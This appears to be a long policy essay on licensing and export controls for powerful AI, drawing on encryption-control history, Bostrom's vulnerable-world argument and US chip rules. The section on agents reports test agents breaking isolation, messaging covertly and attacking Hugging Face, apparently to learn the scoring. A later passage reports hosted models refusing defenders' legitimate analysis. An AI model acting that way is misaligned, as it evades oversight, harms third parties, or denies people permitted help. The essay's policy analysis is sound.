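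Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on his course website. He lost in the district court, but the Sixth Circuit's *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court accepted that national security could outweigh that protection if the government showed that the harm was real and that the rules would reduce it. It did not decide whether the government had shown this, and sent the case back for the district court to consider the rules as amended during the appeal.

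"Code is speech", a common summary of these cases, overstates them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reads *Bernstein* as establishing only that something can be speech even though it is code. He quotes Orin Kerr, another law professor, who criticised *Junger* by arguing that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make it speech. The Third Circuit later reasoned in much the same way in the gun-file case.

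Rozenshtein argues that model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than Snuffle did, because a programmer can read source code but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading billions of numbers. He allows for exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights as a protest or when a ban on sharing them stops people from using a model to express themselves. No court has tested his argument, but the encryption rulings leave room for it because none of the appeals judges protected object code.

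### What remained controlled after 2000

In September 1999 the White House announced that it would allow exports of strong encryption, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put the policy into effect the following January. Companies could sell products with keys of any length to foreign individuals and businesses after a technical review. They could also sell widely available retail products to foreign governments. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online without a review if they told the government where it was.

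Companies still needed a licence to sell other encryption products to foreign governments, and the restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria stayed. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration stopped distinguishing between government and private customers in the European Union and eight other countries. Encryption was still subject to export rules when the bureau's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published *Encryption Simplification* (2008), and it still is. Most companies now comply by classifying their own products and filing reports. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code that uses standard methods have not had to notify anyone.

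### Countries that control use

France went further than the United States and restricted encryption within its borders. It had treated cryptography as war material since 1939. A 1990 law required people to get the prime minister's authorisation before using encryption to keep messages secret, which made the law an operation control. From 1996 users no longer needed authorisation if they deposited their keys with an approved organisation, but few such organisations appeared. In 1998 the government exempted encryption with keys of up to 40 bits.

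In January 1999 the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced that the policy had to change because it left companies and citizens poorly protected on the internet. Two months later the government raised the limit on key length to 128 bits, and a 2004 law removed all restrictions on using encryption. Suppliers must still declare many encryption products to the national cybersecurity agency.

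Other governments still license encryption. Egypt's 2003 telecommunications law forbids using encryption equipment without the consent of the regulator, the armed forces and the security agencies. Russia requires licences for many businesses that develop or distribute encryption products. China once required official approval for nearly all commercial encryption. Its 2020 law exempts ordinary consumer products from import licences and export controls, but requires testing of some products that affect national security.

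Such laws can last for decades without controlling most private use. Millions of Egyptians use WhatsApp, which encrypts messages automatically. The authorities can still enforce the laws against a particular company or person, which may be enough for a government that mainly wants leverage.

### Demands for keys and for access

As governments stopped controlling encryption, several made it an offence to withhold the key. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities order a person to decrypt data or hand over the key. Refusal carries up to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child abuse. Once prosecutors show that someone had the key, the court presumes that they still have it. If the accused produces enough evidence to raise doubt, for example that they may have forgotten a password, prosecutors must prove that they still have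 the key. Under Britain's explosives law, by contrast, the accused must prove an innocent purpose.

France created a similar offence in 2001, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects people against self-incrimination, and courts disagree about whether it lets a suspect refuse to reveal a passcode. Even where the law clearly requires suspects to reveal it, some may refuse because the penalty is shorter than the sentence they would face for what is on the phone.

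Governments can also order companies to help them gain access. A US law of 1994 requires telephone carriers to build networks that police can tap, but not to decrypt messages for which they lack the key. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock the iPhone of a dead gunman from San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case the next month after someone else unlocked the phone. Britain strengthened its powers in 2016. Australia passed a law in 2018 that lets officials order technology companies to build new means of access, but not ones that would create a "systemic weakness".

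In the best-known recent dispute, newspapers reported in February 2025 that the British government had secretly used its powers to order Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts cloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users that month and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop the demand after American officials objected. In October newspapers reported a new order limited to British users.

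The order thus gave the government leverage over a feature that customers could otherwise have switched on lawfully. It probably did little about criminals who used other products. In March 2025, French legislators rejected a proposal to make messaging services give investigators access to messages. A year earlier, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that Russia could not make Telegram weaken encryption for all its users to read the messages of a few.

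Companies sometimes already have the keys to their customers' encrypted data. In January 2026 Microsoft confirmed that it gives the authorities recovery keys for encrypted Windows computers when it receives a valid legal order. Many customers store these keys with Microsoft so they can recover their files if locked out. The arrangement resembles what officials wanted from Clipper, but customers accept it because it is useful to them.

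The security objection to such access has become stronger. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had penetrated US telephone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December, officials advised people to use encrypted messaging.

### Why the American controls gave way

Court losses were probably not the main cause of the new policy. When the White House announced it on 16 September 1999, the government had won against Karn and Junger in the trial courts. Bernstein had won his appeal, but the order protecting him was on hold. Still, the risk of a final defeat may have influenced the details. The exemption for code posted online resolved much of Bernstein's complaint, although officials said the exemption was partly a response to open-source software development.

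Commercial pressure was stronger. By 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls, and companies argued that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. That year, researchers at George Washington University and a software company counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. In the January 2000 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration acknowledged companies' fear that the European Union would let its firms export more freely, and promised that Americans would not be at a disadvantage.

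Foreign supply of encryption had not been enough by itself to get controls lifted, and Clinton had dismissed that argument in 1996. It mattered more once online commerce had made encryption part of ordinary software, because a refused licence could then cost an American company a large sale while the customer could still buy encryption from a foreign supplier.

Governments also had other ways to get information, which made the change easier for them to accept. They could hack a device, ask a company for data it held, or study who was calling whom. For decades the CIA and West German (later German) intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to foreign governments. The rules of 2000 kept the technical review and the licences for many sales to governments, the customers that intelligence agencies cared about most. It is harder to show how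 much these alternatives influenced the decision, since the agencies' assessments were largely secret.

The controls could not stop a determined person from getting PGP, but for years they kept strong encryption out of the standard foreign versions of popular American software. Most people use whatever comes with a product, so this probably preserved some intelligence gathering. The controls also left weaknesses that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that roughly a third of encrypted websites still accepted the short keys of the export era, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. Breaking such a key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing.

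## The security case for controlling who runs AI

American officials fought strong encryption mainly because they feared spies and police would lose information they were already getting. People who want to control powerful AI give five different reasons. One reason concerns *agents*, models that carry out a long series of actions, such as running programs or sending messages, without a person approving each one.

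| Reason for control | What has to be true | Control it would support |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives one person skills that once took a team | Some people want to do great harm but lack the skill; a model helps them more than existing tools do; a permission rule would keep it from them | Licences or identity checks for users |
| Nobody can recall published weights | Copies spread out of reach; users can remove the safeguards; the danger may become clear only after release | Control of publication |
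| Hostile states can use the same system | Foreign governments gain from it; they cannot soon build an equal; losing access slows them down | Export control and checks on customers |
| Agents may act beyond what their operator intended | Well-meaning operators cannot reliably contain them; official conditions would improve containment | Permission to operate, with duties of containment |
| The state will not tolerate a private power it cannot match | A company's model can do something that threatens the state's own position; ordinary law gives the state too little influence over the company | Official direction of the company, or a state monopoly |

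Only the worry about skills leads directly to a licence for individual users, as with guns.

### Skills that once took a team

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data and extort the owners, including to help decide which data to take and how much ransom to demand. Another criminal, with little technical skill, used Claude to build ransomware and sold it as a service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. That December OpenAI warned that its new models could greatly increase the number of people able to carry out cyberattacks. One of its models scored 27 per cent in August on exercises in breaking into test systems, and a newer one scored 76 per cent in November, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI предупредила об угрозе кибербезопасности из-за ее новых моделей ИИ*.

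These cases show that AI is useful to criminals, but not how much it added to what they could already do. Criminals could rent ready-made ransomware long before they could ask a model to write it. If a model only repeats what people can already find with a search engine, restricting the model does little for safety.

Some findings from 2026 are harder to dismiss in this way. In July Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that experts had reviewed for more than two years. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics, and mostly managed the project. For a similar sum, the model also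 improved on the best known attacks against a weakened version of AES, the world's most widely used encryption standard, by a factor of 200 to 800. AES itself remained safe because the weakened version used 7 rounds of scrambling instead of the full 10.

This is a company's account of its own product, but outsiders could check the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says the company gave HAWK's designers the attack in June, before publishing it. The US standards agency, NIST, then dropped HAWK from consideration, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*. A model had done work that normally requires specialists, although the person directing it was a trained scientist with a large budget.

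The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how far AI models can get in a cyberattack without human help. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. In May AISI reported that a newer version had completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

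The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The result is therefore better evidence about small, poorly protected organisations than about banks. AISI also tested the model alone and did not compare beginners using the model with beginners using only ordinary hacking tools.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a trial from the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group, or about four people and five people.

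The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial therefore suggests that the models of that time were unlikely to have a dramatic effect on beginners, but it does not rule out a moderate one. It did not measure the effect on trained scientists, and the models in use by late 2026 are much more capable.

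The evidence that AI adds risk is stronger in computing than in biology. A model can carry out a cyberattack itself, but someone who asks it for help in a laboratory still has to do the physical work, such as keeping cells alive.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the worry about skills its most general form. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful to some degree). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

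Nuclear weapons have done harm without destroying civilization because they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would eventually have failed, because other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world, and some people would have used the weapon to destroy cities.

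He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which he thinks describes the world today, the police cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

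The danger grows with the number of people who can make a city-destroying weapon. Suppose that one person in a million would use such a weapon, and that each person decides independently. If a hundred people can make the weapon, the chance that at least one uses it is about 1 in 10,000. If a million can, the chance is about 63 per cent, and if ten million can, its use is nearly certain.

Bostrom considers four responses to this danger. He sees limited promise in restricting technology or changing the range of human motives, which leaves extremely effective policing and global governance. He concludes that a general defence against such inventions would require constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. The equivalent in AI would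 be to allow hosted models but not downloadable ones.

The argument is valid but open to dispute at several points. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and says only that nobody should be confident it is false. Even if the urn contains a black ball, AI may not be it. The ransomware that criminals have built with AI falls far short of killing 15 per cent of humanity, and an attack on a computer network often fails once the owner repairs the flaw. Bostrom accepts that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable. AI may bring that forward in computing, because the model that finds a flaw can also help to fix it. A vaccine, by contrast, takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

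The remedy is also risky, because a state able to watch everyone all the time could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. Ordinary licensing would not provide the protection Bostrom has in mind, because his scenario requires the police to stop practically every attempt, and gun licences and precursor rules at best make attempts less common. Anyone who supports permits because they think AI could kill millions therefore also needs to show that the system would be strict enough to matter. A less strict system could be enough if the expected harm is only more fraud and extortion, but there would also be less reason to impose it on everybody.

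### Copies that nobody can recall

A provider can correct a mistake with a hosted model by adding a safeguard, closing an account or withdrawing the model, but it cannot do this with weights that people have downloaded. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, a commentary from December 2025, points out that users can easily strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. It gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that was found after release to be able to produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate widely.

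The commentary criticised DeepSeek, a Chinese company, for publishing a strong model without reporting any safety tests. But it also judged that the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and that there were few concrete examples of DeepSeek models causing serious harm. A regulator who acts before release has to rely on a forecast, and nobody can observe the benefits of a model that was never released.

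The urgency depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones. In December 2025 AISI put the gap at roughly four to eight months across general capabilities. With a gap of that length, anyone may be able to do at home what a hosted model could do less than a year earlier. Software companies also have some months to use the better model to find and fix flaws in their software, if they can get access to it.

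Published weights cannot be recalled, which supports regulating their publication, including through the bans on open-weight models that some people propose. This is a poor argument for licensing possession, because officials will have no list of who holds a published model when they learn it is dangerous. Britain could collect its handguns in 1997 only because it had been registering owners since 1920.

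### What foreign governments gain

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, and people stepped in at only four to six important decisions, according to Artificial Ignorance's *AI Roundup 144*. Anthropic could detect the attackers and close their accounts because they used a hosted model. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no provider would have seen them.

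Foreign companies can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities through *distillation*, training a new model on the answers of a better one. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were doing this to American models on an industrial scale, according to NSA's *News & Highlights*. Distillation needs a very large number of answers, so a provider that checks its customers' identities and looks for unusual patterns has some chance of noticing it.

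A licence for American users would do little against a foreign intelligence service, which can get around it with stolen or borrowed identities. Export controls and customer checks fit the problem better, but they work only while foreign alternatives are clearly worse. Such alternatives undermined encryption controls in the 1990s, and China already publishes capable AI models. Refusing access might slow a hostile state by some months while pushing its hackers towards systems that American companies cannot monitor.

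### Agents that exceed their instructions

In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main purpose was to learn how the test was scored.

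Since July, Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported models under test doing things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. In early December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had delayed training its next, more powerful model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety.

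These incidents show that an operator can cause harm without intending to, but not that a licence would have prevented it. Any licensing system would have approved OpenAI, one of the world's best-resourced AI developers, much as vetting would have approved Bruce Ivins at the army's anthrax laboratory. Pathogen rules set conditions on how approved holders work, such as inspections and containment standards. The Hugging Face attack is a better argument for such conditions than for restricting who may hold a model.

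The attack also gave opponents of restriction their best example. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse it, the hosted models they turned to refused to help, because a request to examine attack code looks much like a request to write it. The company used a Chinese open-weight model instead, which a rule against running such models would have prevented.

Supporters of licensing can reply that a victim's security staff should be among those who get permission. That would work if officials or AI companies approved defenders in advance. Hugging Face had to act within days, and a small company or hospital that did not expect an attack would be less likely to already have permission. The European rules on explosives precursors let professionals buy what the public cannot, but they depend on sellers being able to recognise professionals.

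### What AI companies discovered about encryption

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, which protect most internet traffic. In 2024 NIST therefore approved replacements that such a machine should not be able to break. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on *lattices*, regular arrangements of points in many dimensions.

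In late November 2026 rumours spread that AI had broken RSA. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers, none of them about RSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that one describes a new way to attack ML-KEM and ML-DSA with a quantum computer and the other three support the security of lattice encryption. The results came from models Anthropic had not released. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*, a cryptographer who saw the results early said the attack seemed to have come entirely from prompting Claude.

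Nobody could use this attack, because it would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, the basic units of such a machine. Researchers who reviewed the paper told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that this would take many more atoms than the observable universe contains. The attack also beats older methods only when keys are much longer than those in use, and it is far slower at ordinary lengths, as Anthropic said. A review group of 21 cryptographers advised organisations not to delay the move to the new standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old ones.

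On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director's office jointly disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A US official said that a separate NSA warning the same day concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, but would not say which companies had made that discovery (Hindustan Times, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*).

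On 3 December the White House repeated the reassurance after a meeting with six AI and technology companies, CNA (2026) reported. The agencies had reached their conclusion with the companies involved but did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Cryptographers can confirm that Anthropic's published attack is harmless, but the public has only the government's word about the unpublished discovery. The wording also does not rule out a threat that is serious but narrow, or still a few years away.

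The NSA acted as if it expected something similar when it told operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to new encryption faster and to isolate any system they could not fix immediately. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA warned that foreign agencies are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, which is one reason to hurry. The joint statement also predicted that criminals and hostile states would eventually gain the same AI capabilities.

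This evidence supports the worry about dangerous skills, but it also supports defensive use. Testing by a powerful model removed HAWK from consideration before anyone depended on it. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would do more to build public trust in it.

### A private power the state cannot match

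Before its public warning, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to newspaper reports summarised in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026). It reportedly wanted any further work done in a small, separate team in close contact with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this by 4 December. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had reportedly already told his staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

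If the reports are accurate, they are the clearest sign so far of a state trying to limit what a company does with its own model because of what the model might discover. Code-breaking has long been a speciality of a few intelligence agencies, but two private companies may now be able to compete with them. That is a reason to expect governments to intervene, and the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models shows that the US government will do so at short notice.

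But predicting that the state will intervene does not justify the intervention. A supporter has to show that the company's ability endangers the public, and not only the state's advantage. Public safety and state advantage can conflict at the NSA, which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. If a company finds a flaw in a widely used system, the public generally benefits from a quick repair, while an intelligence agency may benefit from keeping the flaw secret and using it. No public evidence suggests that the NSA did this in 2026. It advised replacing the vulnerable systems, and it reportedly already keeps the results of its own AI-assisted tests secret.

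The reported approach was also a request. In 1946, Congress could claim a monopoly on fissile material because the government had built the industry. But private companies own the AI models and have the expertise, so the government depends on them even to learn what dangers the models pose.

### Whose security

The researcher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing powerful models would create a greater danger than the one it was meant to prevent. He reasoned that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the full model away from most people. The companies and agencies that still had access would gain power over everyone else and could use the model to build even stronger ones. People who want power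 would try to take control of those companies and agencies. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and to give as many people as possible the means to defend themselves.

His argument is most persuasive against a system that lets only a handful of organisations hold strong models. It is weaker against licences that many organisations can get, or rules that let the public use hosted models. Even without licensing, power over AI is concentrated, because few companies can afford to train the best systems. Giving everybody the means of defence also protects people only where defence can keep up with attack, which is more plausible for software than for a new disease. Still, unlike licensing plutonium, controlling who may run AI would give a government influence over a tool that people use to write, study and organise.

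In communist Romania, Decree 98 of 1983 required people to get police permission to own a typewriter. They had to give the police a sample of its type, and another each year, so that officers could trace an anonymous leaflet to the machine used. The decree barred anyone with a criminal record, and anyone whose behaviour the authorities considered a danger to public order or state security. It resembled a firearms law in form, with a permit, a register and a list of unsuitable persons, but it guarded against criticism of Nicolae Ceaușescu's government. An engineer, Radu Filipescu, evaded the controls that year by printing thousands of leaflets on homemade equipment, and went to prison for it. The government that replaced Ceaușescu abolished the decree within days of his fall in December 1989.

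Romania's typewriter decree shows why the grounds for refusing a licence matter. The police could turn down an applicant as a danger to the state without saying what harm he might do with the machine. American officials who licensed encryption exports had almost as much freedom to refuse. AI can do harm that a typewriter cannot, such as breaking into a company's network, so the decree does not prove that every AI licence would be a pretext. An AI licence would be much harder to use against critics if it named the harm it was meant to prevent, set a deadline for officials and let a judge overrule them.

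## Chips, rented compute and the first rule on model weights

American officials have tried to control powerful AI mainly through the chips it runs on. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a licence to export the most advanced chips to China. In January 2025 it issued the first US export control on model weights, but it never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. The rule that removed it also limits what foreign data centres may do with American chips, including chips they already have.

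### Why officials start with chips

Chips are easier to control than model weights because they have to be made in factories, while officials cannot count the copies of a file. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best ones. TSMC depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. A government with influence over these three companies can affect almost the whole supply.

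The United States has used this influence to make chip factories check their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set extra checks for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Foundries must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. Without such a rule, a Chinese company could design its own AI chip and have it made abroad.

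Developers also need chips in bulk. Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train the largest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. A data centre of that size is hard to hide because it needs a large building and a lot of electricity. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

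Like fissile material, chips take large industrial plants to make. But a kilogram of plutonium is no more powerful than it was in 1945, while each generation of chips does more than the last. Any limit on the number of chips therefore has to account for their speed. AI chips also have many more civilian users than plutonium ever had.

Chips are harder to count after the first sale, because a buyer in one country can resell them to another. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to build location verification into exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade association, opposes the bill. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the required mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible, and warns that they could undermine foreign customers' trust in American chips.

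### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the Biden administration's last days in office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau wanted to create a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

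Most of the rule concerned chips. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), exporters would in principle have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the first tier could get the most chips, those in the second fewer, and those in the third, which included China, none.

The rule also created an export category for model weights, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. It covered closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California had considered the same threshold in SB 1047. Meta's 16,000 chips, running at roughly the speed Meta achieved, would need about six months to perform that many operations.

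A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any foreign country. Officials would have refused licences by default for countries outside a short list of allies, according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, a legal news site. The rule covered transfers, so an American developer could still have kept the weights and run the model in the United States.

The control also applied to some weights that had never been in the United States. American export law has *foreign direct product rules*, which cover things made abroad with American technology. A new rule of this kind would have covered the weights of a large closed model trained in France, for example, if the data centre was built around American chips. American encryption controls were less effective in the 1990s because foreigners could write equally good programs without American help. This was less of a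 problem for model weights because hardly anyone could train a very large model without Nvidia's chips, at least until other countries made comparable ones.

Open-weight models were exempt. The bureau judged that the best of them were less capable than the best closed models, and that the benefits of letting people publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Both judgements could change as open-weight models improved. Export rules generally do not apply to published information, so a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could, it seems, have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

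### How the weights control ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and on 13 May the Trump administration announced plans to rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told his staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

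ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another year and a half after this announcement. To change a regulation, an agency normally has to publish an amendment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the bureau published none. Officials could have begun enforcing ECCN 4E091 without a new rule or any notice, as the July article in the National Law Review pointed out. Many accounts still treat the announcement as the end of the rule, including one by another law firm, Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

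In May 2026 the GAO concluded that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the regulation was a rule, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. The GAO cannot force an agency to act on such an opinion, and companies still had to choose between following a regulation that remained in force and relying on a promise not to apply it. When Commerce restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models that June, it used private letters instead.

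The formal repeal came on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The law firm Holland & Knight reports in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the bureau removed ECCN 4E091 and the provision on weights trained abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the weights category was removed.

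The first American export category for model weights existed for 22 months but was never enforced, so it provides no evidence about whether such a control would work. Its removal leaves companies with less warning of what the Commerce Department may restrict. The department can still require a licence for a named item by sending a company an *is-informed letter*, which need not be public.

### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

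The export controls of 2022 and 2023 made it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best American chips but still let them rent the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

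Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". These are companies headquartered in Macau, or in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

TPP, or *total processing performance*, is the bureau's measure of a chip's speed. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. To calculate TPP, the bureau takes the number of these steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform per second at its fastest, doubles it to count the multiplication and the addition separately, and multiplies the result by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working with.

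An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 2 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group. Dividing the threshold of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives just under 758, so it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. Press reports rounded this to about 750. The National Law Review calculated much smaller numbers for newer chips.

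| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new threshold is less than half that, although it measures access to computing power and the old one measured shipments.

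At the speed Meta achieved, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so a Chinese company that stays below the threshold can't use one such data centre to train a model that needs that much computation in a useful time. It could still train a good smaller model. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. 758 chips would take about five months to do the same work.

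Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among "linked data centers", which share computing resources over a network, because the bureau counts them together. But a company could apparently stay under the threshold by renting smaller amounts from unconnected providers. This would be of little use for training one large model, which needs thousands of chips in constant communication, but it could work for running many copies of a finished model.

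### Checking the customer's customers

A Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the test includes where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. The rule also covers indirect access. An exporter may need a licence if the data centre's customer is a European company that trains models for a Chinese one, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

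The exporter must therefore find out who uses the data centre. The bureau expects the exporter to obtain information about the centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control any of the centre's customers. If the centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers of explosives precursors in the European Union must check what a business customer wants a chemical for, but a chip exporter must also look into its customer's customers.

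An exemption covers computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people. Systems that generate new text, images or software do not qualify, and the exporter has to report the arrangement. Applying the exemption depends on knowing what customers do with the chips. A data centre can easily record how many chips a customer uses, but the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day.

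The control also applies after the sale. Suppose a data centre in Germany buys 1,000 H100s for local customers and a year later wants to rent them all to a Chinese company. The owner must get a licence from the US government, even if the chips never leave the building and someone else imported them. For the owner, this is an operation control that depends on the customer.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". A data centre that expects to buy newer chips has more reason to take this threat seriously than one that already has all the chips it needs.

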